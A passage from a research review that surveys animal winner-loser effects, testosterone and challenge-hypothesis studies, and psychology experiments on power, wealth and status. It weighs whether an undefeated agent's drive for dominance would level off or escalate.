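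In pigs, which live in groups, the effect lasted three weeks, even though many met and fought new pigs in between. Oldham, Camerlink and colleagues (2020), in *Winner–loser effects overrule aggressiveness during the early stages of contests between pigs*, analysed two contests for each of 255 pigs, one at 10 weeks of age and one at 13. The first threat display came after about 21 seconds when an earlier winner made it, and after 37 seconds when an earlier loser did. The first bite came after 59 seconds for earlier winners and 105 for earlier losers. The researchers had mostly let the pigs settle the first contest themselves, so some winners may always have been quicker to attack. Oldham and colleagues reduced this problem by adjusting for weight, sex and how readily each pig had attacked intruders beforehand.

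Winners were quicker to start, but winning the first contest made no clear difference to whether a pig escalated more or less in the second. Overall, 19 per cent of the pigs reached a higher stage of escalation in the second contest than in the first, and 46 per cent reached a lower one. Pigs that came out of the first fight with many scratches were much less likely to escalate further the next time, a restraint that would not apply to an agent strong enough to win without a scratch.

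| Animal | Wins before the test | Compared with | How long the effect lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field cricket | 1 or 2 | Inexperienced crickets | Present at 5 minutes, gone at 20 |
| Olive fruit fly | 1 or 2 | Inexperienced flies | At least 15 minutes |
| California mouse | 3 | Mice with no wins | At least 2 days |
| Mangrove killifish | 1 | Inexperienced fish | Gone within 4 days |
| Mangrove killifish | 1 | Losers | At least a month |
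| Mosquitofish | A day with a smaller male | Losers | At least a week |
| Pig | 1 | Losers | At least 3 weeks |

All the effects that lasted a week or more come from comparisons with losers, so they may partly reflect the effects of defeat. *Winner and loser effects are modulated by hormonal states* reports an experiment in which 270 killifish were given three wins, three losses or no contests, then tested the same day, a day later or a week later. Wins made the fish more likely to attack or fight back, but not significantly more likely to win, whereas losses clearly reduced both. The effect of experience did not clearly depend on the delay, but this comparison combined wins and losses. The effects of winning may well last a week in killifish, but the evidence is stronger for the effects of losing.

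### Working for the chance to attack

How hard an animal will work for the chance to fight measures its drive more directly than how readily it fights. The review *Translational models of adaptive and excessive fighting* reports that insects, fish, reptiles and mammals will all work for the chance to attack an opponent.

Goodwin, Anumolu and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Repertoires in Outbred Male CD1-Mice Are Associated with Nucleus Accumbens Neuroligin-2*, trained aggressive male mice to press a lever that brought a younger, subordinate male into the cage. The mice had 12 chances a day, each lasting two minutes, with two-minute breaks. Over seven days they pressed more often and sooner, and they attacked in more separate bouts. These changes could reflect an escalating drive, but the mice also had to learn what the lever does, and a rat learning to press for food would show a similar rise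 without getting hungrier.

Some mice seem to want fights very badly. *Compulsive Addiction-like Aggressive Behavior in Mice* (2017) borrowed its tests from research on drug addiction. According to *Featured Paper of the Month* (2017), a summary from the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, the experimenters trained older males to press for a chance to attack younger ones. They offered the mice an alternative reward, punished them for seeking fights, and made them work progressively harder for each fight. About 19 per cent of the mice attacked intensely, were less likely to choose the alternative, worked harder, and kept seeking fights despite punishment. If a drive for dominance varies this much between mice of one strain, the average could level off while a minority escalated.

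Attacking also seems to satiate animals, at least for a while. *Recent advances in understanding the role of the hypothalamic circuit during aggression*, a review that compares aggression with feeding and sex, reports that aggressive animals of several species start fewer attacks as they go on attacking. They start more again after a long interval without aggression, although in some species the satiation persists. Because the evidence concerns attacks rather than lever presses, tired muscles might explain some of the decline. The decline is also compatible with the day-to-day rise that Goodwin and colleagues saw. Satiation could limit how much an undefeated agent with a drive like this fought in a day without necessarily limiting how much it fought in a year.

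Runs of two or three wins provide little evidence about an agent that always wins, but some laboratories have extended them to 20 wins in 20 days. *Altered Hippocampal Neurogenesis and Amygdalar Neuronal Activity in Adult Mice* describes the usual procedure. Two males of equal weight live on either side of a perforated partition, which the experimenters remove for up to ten minutes each day. One male becomes firmly dominant within two or three meetings. *Neurotransmitter Genes in the Nucleus Accumbens* selected the most aggressive males after 20 wins and compared those that had just finished their run with others that had since gone without fights. The deprived males spent more time at the partition facing their neighbour, and when the partition was removed they spent longer on attacks and other hostile acts.

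The result is the opposite of what a ratchet that fades during a pause predicts. It fits a drive that fighting satisfies and that builds up again without fighting, as hunger does. *Altered Expression of Genes Associated with Major Neurotransmitter Systems* instead compares the result to drug addiction, with the long run of wins itself creating the craving. To decide between these two explanations, researchers would need to test whether mice with only two or three wins show the same rebound, and to choose the winners at random rather than by their own success.

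The stakes in these experiments were also small. The pigs fought in a bare arena with nothing to win, and a mouse that pressed a lever got two minutes with a weaker male but no territory, mate or lasting subordinate. The pressing is evidence that the mouse wants to attack. To test whether it wants rank, an experimenter could let it press for a subordinate that always gives way but that it cannot reach to bite.

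## What hormones do after a win and during secure rank

Staged contests rarely follow a winner for more than a few weeks, but researchers can track wild animals' hormones for years by collecting their droppings. They usually measure testosterone, which rises in many male animals when they fight. If testosterone fell once a male's rank was secure, his drive for dominance might be levelling off. If it climbed with every win, that could be the mechanism behind the ratchet model.

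### The challenge hypothesis

The leading theory of how testosterone responds to rivals came from studies of birds. Wingfield (2005) recounts that when experimenters staged intrusions into the territories of wild song sparrows, the males' testosterone rose within 10 to 30 minutes. Based on such findings, Wingfield, Hegner and colleagues proposed in *The "Challenge Hypothesis"* (1990) that testosterone rises when rivals challenge a male and falls back when they do not. Under the hypothesis, a male bird has little testosterone outside the breeding season. When breeding begins, the level rises enough for him to produce sperm and court females. It approaches its physical maximum only when he competes with other males.

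According to the hypothesis, males' testosterone does not stay at its maximum because high levels have drawbacks. A male with too much testosterone neglects his young, is more likely to get hurt, burns more energy and resists disease less well. *The costs of dominance* (Muehlenbein and Watts, 2010), a study of wild chimpanzees, also lists the last two effects.

The challenge hypothesis holds that testosterone responds to a challenge, whoever wins, so it predicts that an agent with no challengers will have low testosterone however many fights it has won. The sociologist Allan Mazur's biosocial model of status, which drew on studies of rhesus monkeys, instead predicts that testosterone rises after a victory and falls after a defeat. In his model, the rise makes the winner readier to compete again, so repeated wins could escalate its drive for dominance.

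Later researchers found that the challenge hypothesis had conflated two kinds of change in testosterone. *Harem-holding males do not rise to the challenge* (Pappano and Beehner, 2014) describes a review that separated the seasonal rise in birds from the response to a particular rival. Male blue tits, for example, have much more testosterone in the breeding season, but it did not rise further when experimenters simulated an intruder. More than half of the species in the review showed the same pattern. Pappano and Beehner add that the hypothesis was a way of comparing species, so it leaves out much that matters to an individual, such as whether he expects the fight, whether he wins, and his testosterone level beforehand.

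### A takeover and the year after it

Pappano and Beehner tested these ideas on geladas, large grass-eating monkeys of the Ethiopian highlands. A leader male lives with a harem of up to twelve females. Bachelors live in all-male groups, and a bachelor usually gains access to females by defeating a leader and taking his harem. Over six years, the researchers collected 2,730 fecal samples from 133 males, including males involved in 30 takeovers.

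In the week of a takeover, testosterone rose in both winners and losers above its level in the previous three months, with no detectable difference between them. This fits the challenge hypothesis better than Mazur's model. Over the following year, testosterone fell steadily in both but stayed higher in winners.

The size of these changes is uncertain, because Pappano and Beehner analysed the logarithm of testosterone without stating its base. The software they used defaults to natural logarithms, but the table converts the results under both possible bases. Pappano and Beehner also rounded the slope of the decline to −0.001 per day, and its standard error and test statistic imply a value between about −0.0010 and −0.0015.

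| Result | If natural logarithms | If base 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the week of a takeover | 26% | 70% |
| Fall over the following year | 32–42% | 58–72% |
| Winners above losers during that year | 16% | 40% |

Testosterone fell over the year in new leaders, but it also fell in deposed leaders, who had not got what they wanted. The fall therefore doesn't show that a male gradually relaxes once he has won a harem. It was also larger than the rise in the takeover week, so it can't be only that rise wearing off, unless testosterone kept climbing after the first week. Ageing probably explains some of it. Pappano and Beehner left age out of this analysis because it increases with the days since a male's takeover. Elsewhere in the study, older males had less testosterone, and if the researchers entered age in years, ageing would account for roughly an eighth to a sixth of the decline.

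Leaders' testosterone also did not rise in months with many takeovers, when they had most reason to prepare for a fight, although bachelors' did. Most takeovers happen between February and June. Leaders had more testosterone than bachelors over the year as a whole, but the fitted model implies that the two groups have equal levels in a month with about two takeovers, and that bachelors have more in a month with more takeovers than that.

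Pappano and Beehner suspect that the leaders' testosterone was low because they were in poor condition. The takeover season falls largely at the end of the dry season, when geladas have to dig for food, and leaders also spend energy guarding females. Leaders had slightly more testosterone when more rain had fallen, whereas bachelors showed no clear link with rain. The researchers had not measured the animals' energy balance, so this explanation remains untested. A leader's testosterone still rose when a bachelor attacked him, so his low level beforehand did not show that he had stopped caring about his rank.

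Gelada leaders do not hold their rank securely. A harem with a single male changes hands about once every three years, and about 86 per cent of challenges succeed. The study tracks testosterone in males who have won once and will probably lose later, and its analysis of the year after a win includes only males who kept their harems for at least that long.

### The cost of the top rank in baboons

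Gesquiere and colleagues (2011), in *Life at the Top*, followed 125 male savannah baboons in five groups in Amboseli, Kenya, for nine years. Higher-ranking males had more testosterone, and the link was about as strong in stable months as in unstable ones. Many researchers had expected the link to appear only while the hierarchy was unstable. Gesquiere and colleagues counted a month as stable if the same males had held the top three ranks in the month before and the month after.

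A settled rank did not bring a baboon's testosterone down to the level of his subordinates, which counts against the simplest form of the challenge hypothesis. However, three months without a change at the top is a short time, and a male whose rank looks settled to an observer may still be watching a younger rival. The comparison also cannot show that high rank raised testosterone, since males with more of it may have been better at rising in rank.

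Alpha males, who hold the top rank, had no more testosterone than the beta males just below them, but they had more glucocorticoids, hormones that release energy when an animal is under strain. Glucocorticoid levels generally fell as rank rose, but alphas had about as much as males ranked ninth to fourteenth. Differences in temperament cannot fully explain the gap between alphas and betas, because males who held both ranks at different times had higher levels as alphas.

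Alphas and betas faced similar rates of challenge from males just below them, and females groomed them about equally often. But alphas had 17 per cent more aggressive encounters and spent 29 per cent more time guarding fertile females. Gesquiere and colleagues suggested that both activities were wearing them out. Duke Today's *Being a Ladies’ Man Comes at a Price for Alpha Male Baboons* (2025) reports on a larger follow-up, which used 14 years of records on 204 males. Alphas had 6 per cent more glucocorticoids than other males and less of a thyroid hormone that falls when an animal burns more energy than it eats. Both hormones varied with how long an alpha guarded females, but not with how often he threatened or bullied other males. A guarding male follows the female when she walks off, even if he has just started digging up food.

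Susan Alberts, one of the researchers, suggested that an established alpha may not need to fight much, because he can scare off a rival by raising an eyebrow or flashing his fangs. *The epigenetic impacts of social stress*, a review, likewise describes secure rank in male primates as easy to hold by intimidation. At least in these baboons, using the rank to monopolise females takes more energy than holding it. An alpha may therefore limit his demands because he is tired and hungry, even if he would like to guard more females, and an agent that never got tired or hungry would not have that limit.

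### Fights without a winner

A mirror lets researchers separate fighting from winning, because a reflection matches the animal's attacks and never gives way. Oliveira, Carneiro and Canario (2005), in *Behavioural endocrinology*, let male Mozambique tilapia, a cichlid fish, fight their own reflections. The fish behaved aggressively, but their androgens, the hormone group that includes testosterone, did not rise significantly. Oliveira explained in Milius's report for *Science News* (2005) that "the fish need to know whether they are winning."

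Another kind of fish gave the opposite result. Dijkstra, Schaafsma and colleagues (2012), in *‘Winner effect’ without winning*, showed 13 male cichlids from Lake Victoria a mirror for 20 minutes and 12 others a sheet of black glass. The males shown the mirror ended up with more testosterone in their blood. In a separate experiment, males that had just fought a mirror met opponents of the same size that had not, and won 18 of the 25 fights that produced a winner. Fighting without winning was apparently enough to produce a winner effect, at least for the next few minutes. Dijkstra and colleagues think a longer effect may still require a real win.

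They also point out that the tilapia study measured hormones in urine, which may not closely follow hormones in the blood. Oliveira and Canário (2011), in *Nemo through the looking-glass*, had already answered a similar criticism. They noted that the same method had detected a rise after fights with real opponents, and that a quail study measuring hormones in droppings had found a rise after real fights but none after mirror fights. The disagreement remains unresolved. Oliveira and Canário argue that it bears on what the hormone is for. The hormone probably prepares the animal for later contests if it rises only when one side starts to win, but it may help with the fight in progress if fighting alone raises it.

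If the hormone depends on signs of winning, an agent that never loses might keep getting small surges when rivals back away, just as the crickets' aggression rose when opponents retreated. If it depends on fighting, the surges stop when the last rival gives up. Neither mirror experiment tested which is true, because a reflection never retreats.

A rival that never yields may also keep aggression going. In *Repeated competition influences neural response, but not neurogenesis or physiology*, Siamese fighting fish kept attacking a mirror daily for three weeks. The researchers think this may be because the fish could never settle the fight, although the mock fights may also have been too mild to deter them. The first explanation would fit the setpoint model, since a fish that cannot beat its reflection never reaches its target.

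### Winners and losers in people

Researchers have many more contests to study in people, from tennis matches to rigged computer games. *Effects of competition outcome on testosterone concentrations in humans* (Geniole, Bird and colleagues, 2017) pooled 60 comparisons of winners with losers, covering more than 2,500 people. Testosterone rose more in winners than in losers, by 0.20 standard deviations. It rose by about 7.9 per cent in winners and fell by 0.8 per cent in losers, though the fall was too small to distinguish from no change.

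The difference was 0.43 standard deviations outside the laboratory, mostly in sport, and only 0.08 inside it. Geniole and colleagues suggest that athletes care more about winning than laboratory volunteers do. That is plausible, but an earlier meta-analysis by John Archer, with only 12 comparisons, found a larger difference in the laboratory (0.38) than in sport (0.05). Geniole and colleagues also found a larger number of statistically significant results than such small studies should have produced, which can mean that researchers leave disappointing results unpublished.

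Athletes, like animals in unrigged fights, may win because of qualities they already had, such as fitness or confidence, and those qualities might also raise testosterone. When experimenters decided the winner in advance, the difference between winners and losers shrank to 0.03 standard deviations, practically nothing. Most rigged contests took place in laboratories, though, so either the rigging or the dullness of laboratory tasks could explain the small effect.

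*Tandem Androgenic and Psychological Shifts in Male Reproductive Effort* describes an experiment that manipulated who appeared to win a sporting race. Afterwards, the apparent winners had clearly higher testosterone than the apparent losers. This difference came more from a 7 per cent fall in the losers than from a 5 per cent rise in the winners, and the rise was not statistically significant. Believing that one has won may therefore affect testosterone in a contest that people care about, but much of the gap may be an effect of defeat, as it may be in many of the animal studies.

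Easy victories do not seem to have a special effect. In *Comparison of clear and narrow outcomes on testosterone levels in social competition*, a laboratory study of 156 people, testosterone rose by about 2 per cent in clear winners, fell by about 3 per cent in narrow winners, and rose by 1 or 2 per cent in losers. These changes are small compared with the variation between people. Whether people compete alone or in a team may matter more than the margin of victory. *Endocrine and aggressive responses to competition are moderated by contest outcome* found that testosterone rose in men who won alone and fell in men who won as a team, while naturally cycling women showed the opposite pattern. Testosterone is therefore an unreliable guide to how much a man wants to win.

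### From falling hormones to a satisfied drive

One possible argument from this evidence for the setpoint model is that testosterone moves males to compete and falls when nobody challenges them, so their drive for dominance must fall too. Experiments give the first premise some support. Dijkstra and colleagues cite a study in which castrated California mice that received testosterone after a fight were more aggressive in the next one, and another in which a drug that blocks androgens abolished the winner effect in tilapia. But Hirschenhauser (2013) concluded that the hormone's role in the winner effect was still unclear, because the outcome of a fight does not always explain how testosterone changes.

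A fall in testosterone is weak evidence that the drive for dominance has fallen too. The challenge hypothesis explains the fall by the fact that keeping testosterone high harms the animal, and it does so whether or not the animal is content. Low testosterone in an unchallenged male is therefore equally compatible with a satisfied drive and with a drive that is still strong when he has no rival to fight.

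Testosterone also changes for reasons that have little to do with rank. It fell with age in the geladas and may have fallen with hunger. Grebe notes in a meta-analysis that many studies find lower testosterone among fathers and men in lasting relationships. A conqueror's testosterone might fall as he married, had children and grew old, and a doctor could easily mistake the decline for a sign of satisfied ambition.

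What an animal has learned can also outlast the hormone. A month after a rigged contest, the outcome still affected how readily a killifish would display and attack. A ruler who has learned that everyone gives way may keep making demands without any surge in testosterone, and may ask for more each year because people rarely refuse. His testosterone level would at best indicate how ready he is to fight.

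The same caution applies to the high testosterone of high-ranking baboons in stable months, which could reflect mating, muscle or the qualities that won them their rank. To test whether testosterone sustains the drive for dominance, an experimenter would have to hold it steady in some secure males, let it fall in others, and measure how hard each group worked for access to a rival. If both groups lost interest equally, falling testosterone could not be the reason.

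The hormone evidence makes it unlikely that testosterone keeps building up with every win. If each win added 7.9 per cent to a man's testosterone and none of it faded, ten wins in a row would more than double it and thirty would multiply it nearly tenfold. Testosterone has a physical maximum, and staying near it harms an animal. A drive that depended on this hormone alone would therefore have to level off during a long run of victories, though possibly at a high and dangerous point. Unlimited escalation would need some other source, such as learning or a rising target.

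## Laboratory studies of whether people with power want more

Psychologists can assign power to volunteers at random, so that ambitious people are no more likely to get it, and then measure whether having it makes people want more. The power is usually slight, such as an hour in charge of strangers doing a puzzle or a few minutes imagining being a boss. These experiments suggest that people can reach a point where they want no more power, at least if they seek it for their own freedom, whereas experiments on wealth and status suggest that people who have more also want more.

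### Power and choice as substitutes

*Power and Choice* (2011), by M. Ena Inesi and four colleagues, reports six experiments on the idea that power over others and choice in one's own life both satisfy a need for control. If they do, people who lack one should want more of the other, and people who already have one should gain little from also having the other.

The Association for Psychological Science's *It's All About Control* describes an experiment in which participants read about a boss or an employee and thought about how they would feel in that role. The researchers then told them they could buy eyeglasses or ice cream from a shop with three options or one with fifteen. People who had imagined being the employee were willing to drive farther or wait longer to reach the shop with more options. In other experiments, people deprived of choice expressed a greater desire for a powerful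 position. Participants were content when they had power, choice or both, and distinctly dissatisfied only when they had neither.

This resembles the one-sided version of the setpoint model, in which only a shortage has an effect. A woman who already chooses her own projects and hours would have little reason to want subordinates. However, comparing imaginary bosses with imaginary employees cannot show whether the bosses wanted choice less than usual or the employees wanted it more, and only the first would be satiation. The finding about contentment is closer to what the setpoint model predicts, although people can be content with a job and still apply for a promotion.

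### Freedom from others and control over others

A boss usually has both influence over other people and some autonomy, so a wish to be the boss could be a wish for either. Joris Lammers and three colleagues separated the two in nine studies published in 2016. People who experienced power as autonomy wanted it more, but experiencing it as influence did not predict how much they wanted it. Gaining autonomy, but not influence, reduced the desire for power. The researchers found this in Europe, the United States and India, and concluded that people want power mainly to control their own fate.

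Influence may have failed to reduce the desire for power for either of two reasons. People may not have wanted much influence to begin with, as Lammers and his colleagues believe, so gaining it would satisfy nothing. Or they may have wanted it so much that no amount could satisfy them. Because the second explanation is also possible, the result is weaker evidence against escalation than it first appears.

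Two of the nine studies used a memory task that Leach, Weick and Lammers, in *Does Influence Beget Autonomy?*, repeated with 298 students. Some students spent seven minutes writing about a time when they had control over others, and some about a time when they had none. Others wrote about being free from other people's control or being under it, and a comparison group described their last grocery trip. Everyone then rated how much control they had in that situation over other people and over what happened to them. Leach and colleagues combined these ratings with those of 498 people from earlier studies.

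As expected, people reported much more influence in memories of controlling others than in memories of having no control over others, a difference of 1.62 standard deviations. But they reported only 0.15 standard deviations more autonomy, which is not distinguishable from zero. They had felt about as free when controlling others as when buying groceries. People who recalled controlling others had felt much freer than people under someone else's control (by 1.41 standard deviations), but less free than people who recalled being left alone (by 0.70). The estimate of 0.15 is imprecise (95 per cent confidence interval −0.47 to 0.77), so influence may bring a fair amount of freedom in some settings.

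In a further survey of 266 students, those who felt more influential also tended to feel more in control of their own lives, but the correlation was weak (0.21), and weaker still among students who already felt powerful. Leach and colleagues suggest that responsibility and scrutiny grow with influence. A newly promoted manager, for example, directs more people but also has to look after them, explain her decisions and undergo appraisals.

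This could make a person's desire for power seem endless. Suppose a man wants to run his own life and thinks that promotion will let him. Each promotion brings more subordinates but hardly any more freedom, so he tries for the next one. He keeps seeking power because he still lacks the freedom he wanted at the start. Leach and colleagues note some evidence from the last of the nine studies that autonomy does rise at the very top of an organisation, where nobody is left to evaluate or control the person in charge. If so, his interest in power should fade once he runs the company. An agent that nobody could challenge would already have that autonomy, so if it wanted power only for autonomy, it would have little reason to seek more.

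### Wanting more wealth and status

Zhechen Wang, Jolanda Jetten and Niklas Steffens found a different pattern in *The more you have, the more you want?* (2020). According to Wang's summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they asked more than 1,000 Americans how much they agreed with statements such as "I would like to be wealthy". People with higher incomes, and those who placed themselves in a higher social class, agreed more strongly. The same pattern appeared in World Values Survey data from more than 150,000 people in 78 countries and regions.

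These surveys cannot show that having money makes people want it, because people who want money badly may work harder to get it. Social classes may also differ in what they are willing to do to get ahead. *Power and Social Advantage*, from the University of Virginia's Darden business school, summarises research by Belmi in which people of lower social class were less interested in gaining powerful positions by political means, and therefore less interested in powerful positions generally. A factory worker may avoid competing for an office because he dislikes the scheming involved, but might enjoy the office if someone gave it to him.

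To test cause and effect, Wang's team invited people to start a new life in an invented society called Bimboola. They randomly made some participants wealthy and others less wealthy, then asked them to choose a house, a car and a holiday. The wealthy chose among mansions, expensive sports cars and trips such as two weeks' skiing in Switzerland, while the less wealthy chose among shabby houses, cheap old cars and outings such as half a day of window-shopping. Afterwards the wealthy reported a stronger desire for wealth and, according to the paper's abstract, for status.

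The Bimboola experiments are the most direct evidence for escalation among these studies, but their results have other possible explanations. There was no middle group, so the difference may come from imagined poverty lowering the desire for wealth, as people sometimes stop wanting what they cannot have. A rich person can also agree with "I would like to be wealthy" because he wants to stay rich. Participants who had just chosen a mansion may also have answered as they thought a mansion owner would.

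The wealthy participants were also more likely to agree with "My wealth defines who I am", and Wang's team thinks this led them to want more. A similar process could strengthen a drive for dominance. A general who has won one battle may not see winning as part of who he is, but after ten he may think of himself as a conqueror and feel diminished by peace. His drive would then rise as he kept winning and not fall back, though it could level off once he could hardly think of himself as anything else.

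Anderson, Hildreth and Sharps (2020), in *The Possession of High Status Strengthens the Status Motive*, reached a similar conclusion about respect. One possible reason is that people want what they think they can get. An admired surgeon can expect more admiration, while someone ignored by colleagues may decide not to care what they think. If so, the desire would rise as an agent became more confident of success, and stop rising once the agent was certain of it.

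*Asymmetric Effects of Holding Power Versus Status* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2023) reports four studies and a supplementary one supporting the idea that holding power increases the motivation for status, whereas holding status does not necessarily increase the motivation for power. When someone else in the group had the respect, people with power became competitive towards that person. If they failed to win respect themselves, they became distressed and contributed less to the group. A supervisor whom everyone obeys but nobody admires might therefore start competing with a popular junior colleague, and a tyrant who has secured obedience might increase his demands by seeking admiration as well.

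In all of these experiments, people wanted more wealth or status. None of them shows that having power over others increases the desire for it, which would be the best evidence for a ratchet in the drive for dominance. Power may also strengthen desires of every kind. Guinote (2016), in a review of research on power, describes a framework in which power intensifies wanting and goal-seeking in whatever areas people think important. Power would then make someone who cares about chess pursue it more eagerly, and would have the same effect on someone who cares about dominating others. To show that power strengthens the drive for dominance in particular, an experimenter would have to measure several desires and find that the desire for dominance grew more than the rest.

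### Leaders who can lose their place

If people seek power partly to protect what they have, as Hobbes argued, a secure leader should behave differently from one who might lose the position. *The essential tension between leadership and power* (Maner and Mead, 2010) reports five experiments comparing the two. *Dominance and Prestige* (Maner and Case, 2016) describes the method. A questionnaire measured how strongly participants wanted authority, with statements such as "I like to give orders and get things going". Some participants then led a group for the whole session, others led but could lose the role depending on how everyone performed, and the rest worked in groups of equals. Leaders directed the work and decided how much to pay their subordinates.

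The experimenters mentioned in passing that one subordinate was unusually skilled at the group's task, which in one experiment was building a puzzle. Insecure leaders who strongly wanted authority tended to make this person the timekeeper, who had almost no influence on the puzzle, and to give the more important jobs to less competent people. In another experiment, such leaders excluded the skilled subordinate and kept an inept one. They also withheld most of the best clues when sharing them would have helped the group. Leaders who wanted authority just as much did none of these things when their position was secure.

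Related experiments found the same pattern in other behaviour. Insecure leaders who wanted authority limited the messages a skilled subordinate could exchange with others, or put that person in a room alone, even though they knew the group would do better working together. When they arranged the chairs, they put their own about 5 inches from the skilled person's, compared with 25 inches in groups of equals. Those who worried more about being outperformed sat closer. By contrast, leaders who mainly wanted respect gave the skilled subordinate an influential role even when they could lose their own role.

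Maner and Case suggest that unstable power may be more corrupting than absolute power. In their studies, secure and insecure leaders had the same authority and differed only in whether they could lose it. This resembles the test in which a fence holds back an animal's only serious rival. Their evidence fits both the setpoint model and Hobbes's account.

But secure leaders could not lose their rank, so they had nothing to gain by holding back a talented subordinate. Even an insatiably ambitious leader might have treated a skilled subordinate well in that position. Their good behaviour shows that they stopped defending themselves when there was no danger, but not whether they still wanted more. A secure leader might have taken a second group if the experimenters had offered one, or used his control over pay to make his subordinates flatter him.

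Maner and Mead also found that insecure leaders stopped undermining the group when it was competing against a rival group, presumably because they needed their most talented people to win. A ruler who had defeated every foreign enemy would no longer have this reason to tolerate able subordinates, and could become harsher at home if he still feared a coup.

People also seem to care more about keeping status than about gaining it. In *Holding your place*, Yong, Pettit and Spataro (2010) found that people would pay more, and worked harder, to avoid losing status than to gain it. In a third experiment, people at risk of losing status put more resources into their own standing than people with a chance of gaining status. Doing so came at the expense of the group and of money they might have earned.

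An agent that knew it could not lose would not have this stronger motive, so security should calm it. But the same preference makes gains hard to give up. Suppose a courtier would pay 5 gold coins for a place nearer the throne and 8 to avoid losing it once he had it. He will defend the place more fiercely than he fought for it, even if he has no interest in moving even closer.

### Whether first place is enough

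People could want high status, or they could want higher status than others have. *Striving for superiority* (Anderson and Hildreth, 2016) tested which matters more. In groups of five, 226 students rated each other on the basis of false personality scores. Each student then received false results, which said that the group had rated their status as 4 or 6 out of 7 and that the others had received an average of 4 or 6. The students then answered questions about their mood, self-esteem and satisfaction with life, which the researchers combined into one measure of well-being.

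Students felt better when their own status was higher and when other people's was lower. The two effects were about the same size, explaining 6.7 and 5.7 per cent of the variation in well-being. Students with a 6 felt better when the others had a 4 than when everyone had a 6, although this difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). When everyone had the same status, students felt no better with a 6 than with a 4. Anderson and Hildreth concluded that the students cared only about their standing relative to others. That may be too strong, because an experiment of this size could easily miss a small benefit from everyone having higher status.

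In a second study, 715 people online chose between two imaginary groups. In the first group, the participant's status would be 5 and everyone else's would average 6. In the second, everyone else's would average 4, and the participant's would be one of seven values. Each person saw only one of the seven values.

| Own status in the second group | Compared with others' average | Chose the second group | Expected to be happier there |
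|---|---|---|---|
| 5.00 | 1.00 above | 75% | 75% |
| 4.75 | 0.75 above | 66% | 70% |
| 4.50 | 0.50 above | 64% | 62% |
| 4.08 | 0.08 above | 53% | 59% |
| 3.67 | 0.33 below | 44% | 50% |
| 3.50 | 0.50 below | 31% | 37% |
| 3.33 | 0.67 below | 27% | 29% |

Just over half would give up almost a full point of their own status to be slightly above average instead of a point below it. Anderson and Hildreth summarised the answers with a number, γ, that measures how much people care about their relative position. In effect, they assumed that people value a group as follows:

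value = own status ÷ (others' average status)^γ

Someone with a γ of 0 cares only about their own level, and someone with a γ of 1 cares only about the ratio of their level to other people's. The average γ was 0.52 when people chose a group and 0.56 when they said where they would be happier. Neither study found consistent differences between men and women, or between narcissists and others, so the wish to rank above others does not seem limited to a few unusual people.

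An agent with a relative goal might want only to be first, and it reaches that goal when it passes its last rival. Or it might want the widest possible gap, in which case it still has reason to continue after reaching first place. In the formula above, a wider lead is always worth more. For someone with a γ of 0.5 and the maximum status of 7, the group is worth 3.5 if the others' status averages 4 and 7 if it averages 1. He cannot rise any further, but he can double the group's value to him by lowering everyone else's status.

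The survey weakly suggests that the size of the gap matters. If people cared only about being above average, the second group should have lost much of its appeal once it put them below average. The share choosing it fell only from 53 to 44 per cent at that point, a smaller drop than those just before and after. But only about 100 people answered each version, so a difference of 9 percentage points could easily be chance. Being above average is also different from being first, and nobody had to choose between a narrow lead and a wide one.

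Wang, Jetten and Steffens (2022), in *Restless in an Unequal World*, found in two experiments and a survey of 141,477 people in 73 countries and regions that higher inequality makes people want more wealth and status. Upper-class people were more likely to want more because they compared themselves with others, and lower-class people because they wished to improve their lives. This suggests that a bigger lead does not satisfy the people who hold it. However, most rich people can still see someone richer, who is further ahead in an unequal society, so we can infer little from the study about what someone with no equals would want.

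People who want a wider lead may want it partly for safety, since a narrow lead is easy to lose. To separate this motive from a desire for the wider lead itself, an experimenter could guarantee some participants first place and then offer to sell them a larger lead. Participants who cared only about reaching or keeping first place should not pay.

### Imagined power and stated wants

Most of the evidence on what people want comes from what they say they want, and people have reasons to hide ambition. Choi and Anderson (2024), in *Be careful what you wish for*, found that people gave less status to those who seemed to desire it more, mainly because they thought such people cared less about others. People with low status may therefore play down their ambition to keep what respect they have, while those at the top may feel free to admit it. High-status people would then report a stronger desire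 even if both groups wanted status equally. Anderson and Hildreth suspected something similar in their survey, where people seemed less competitive than in the laboratory.

Asking people to imagine or remember having power may also fail to make them feel powerful. Both methods are forms of priming, in which an experimenter uses a brief task to put people in a certain frame of mind. Of 70 close replications of social priming experiments, only 12 found a statistically significant effect in the original direction, and all 12 had at least one of the original researchers on the team. None of the 52 replications by independent teams found such an effect. These experiments covered many topics besides power. But in a set of studies on whether feeling powerful makes people care less about their reputation, only a carefully modified version of the memory task worked as intended, and three preregistered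 studies found no overall effect on concern for reputation.

*Effects of Participant Displeasure on the Social-Psychological Study of Power* (Rinderknecht, 2019) reports that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, widely dislike the memory task. Two of the samples Leach and colleagues combined came from that website. An annoyed worker may write down the first memory that comes to mind and answer the remaining questions carelessly.

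These problems affect some results more than others. Leach and colleagues asked people how much freedom they had in a remembered episode, so their finding does not depend on the memory changing how people feel now. The findings that power reduces the desire for choice and that wealth increases the desire for wealth do depend on a few minutes of imagination changing what people want. Maner and Mead gave participants a small amount of real authority and recorded what they did with it, which is more convincing than asking them. However, many of the follow-up experiments come from the same laboratory. The pattern also appears only in people who already want authority, so an independent replication would need a large sample.

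Even if these experiments were perfectly reliable, they wouldn't test the effect of repeated gains, which matters most for an agent that never loses. A participant who becomes rich in Bimboola makes one large gain. The experiments can't show whether his desire for wealth would grow by the same amount with each further gain or stop growing after the first.

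## Repeated measurements of ordinary people and of leaders in office

Studies that question the same people repeatedly can follow real gains as they happen and compare each person with their own past. This matters because a pattern across people may be reversed within each person. Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2020), in *The ups and downs of social life*, give the example that fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they are more skilled, but any one typist makes more mistakes when hurrying. Similarly, powerful people might want power more than others do, even if each of them wants it a little less after every promotion.

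Measuring the same people repeatedly rules out fixed differences, such as upbringing, but it does not establish what causes what, because a single event can change two things at once. A student who wins a prize may feel both more respected and more pleased with herself, without the first feeling causing the second. If one feeling changes sooner than the other, it will seem to predict the later change.

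### Status and narcissism

The desire for status could escalate through narcissism if being respected makes people more narcissistic and narcissism makes them want more respect. Jordan and Mahadevan (2026), in *Ego, Elevation, and Exclusion*, looked for this loop in 528 Canadian university students, who completed up to three online surveys two weeks apart. The students reported how much they wanted status, how respected and how accepted they felt, and how narcissistic they were. The study focused mainly on grandiose narcissism, the arrogant and self-promoting kind.

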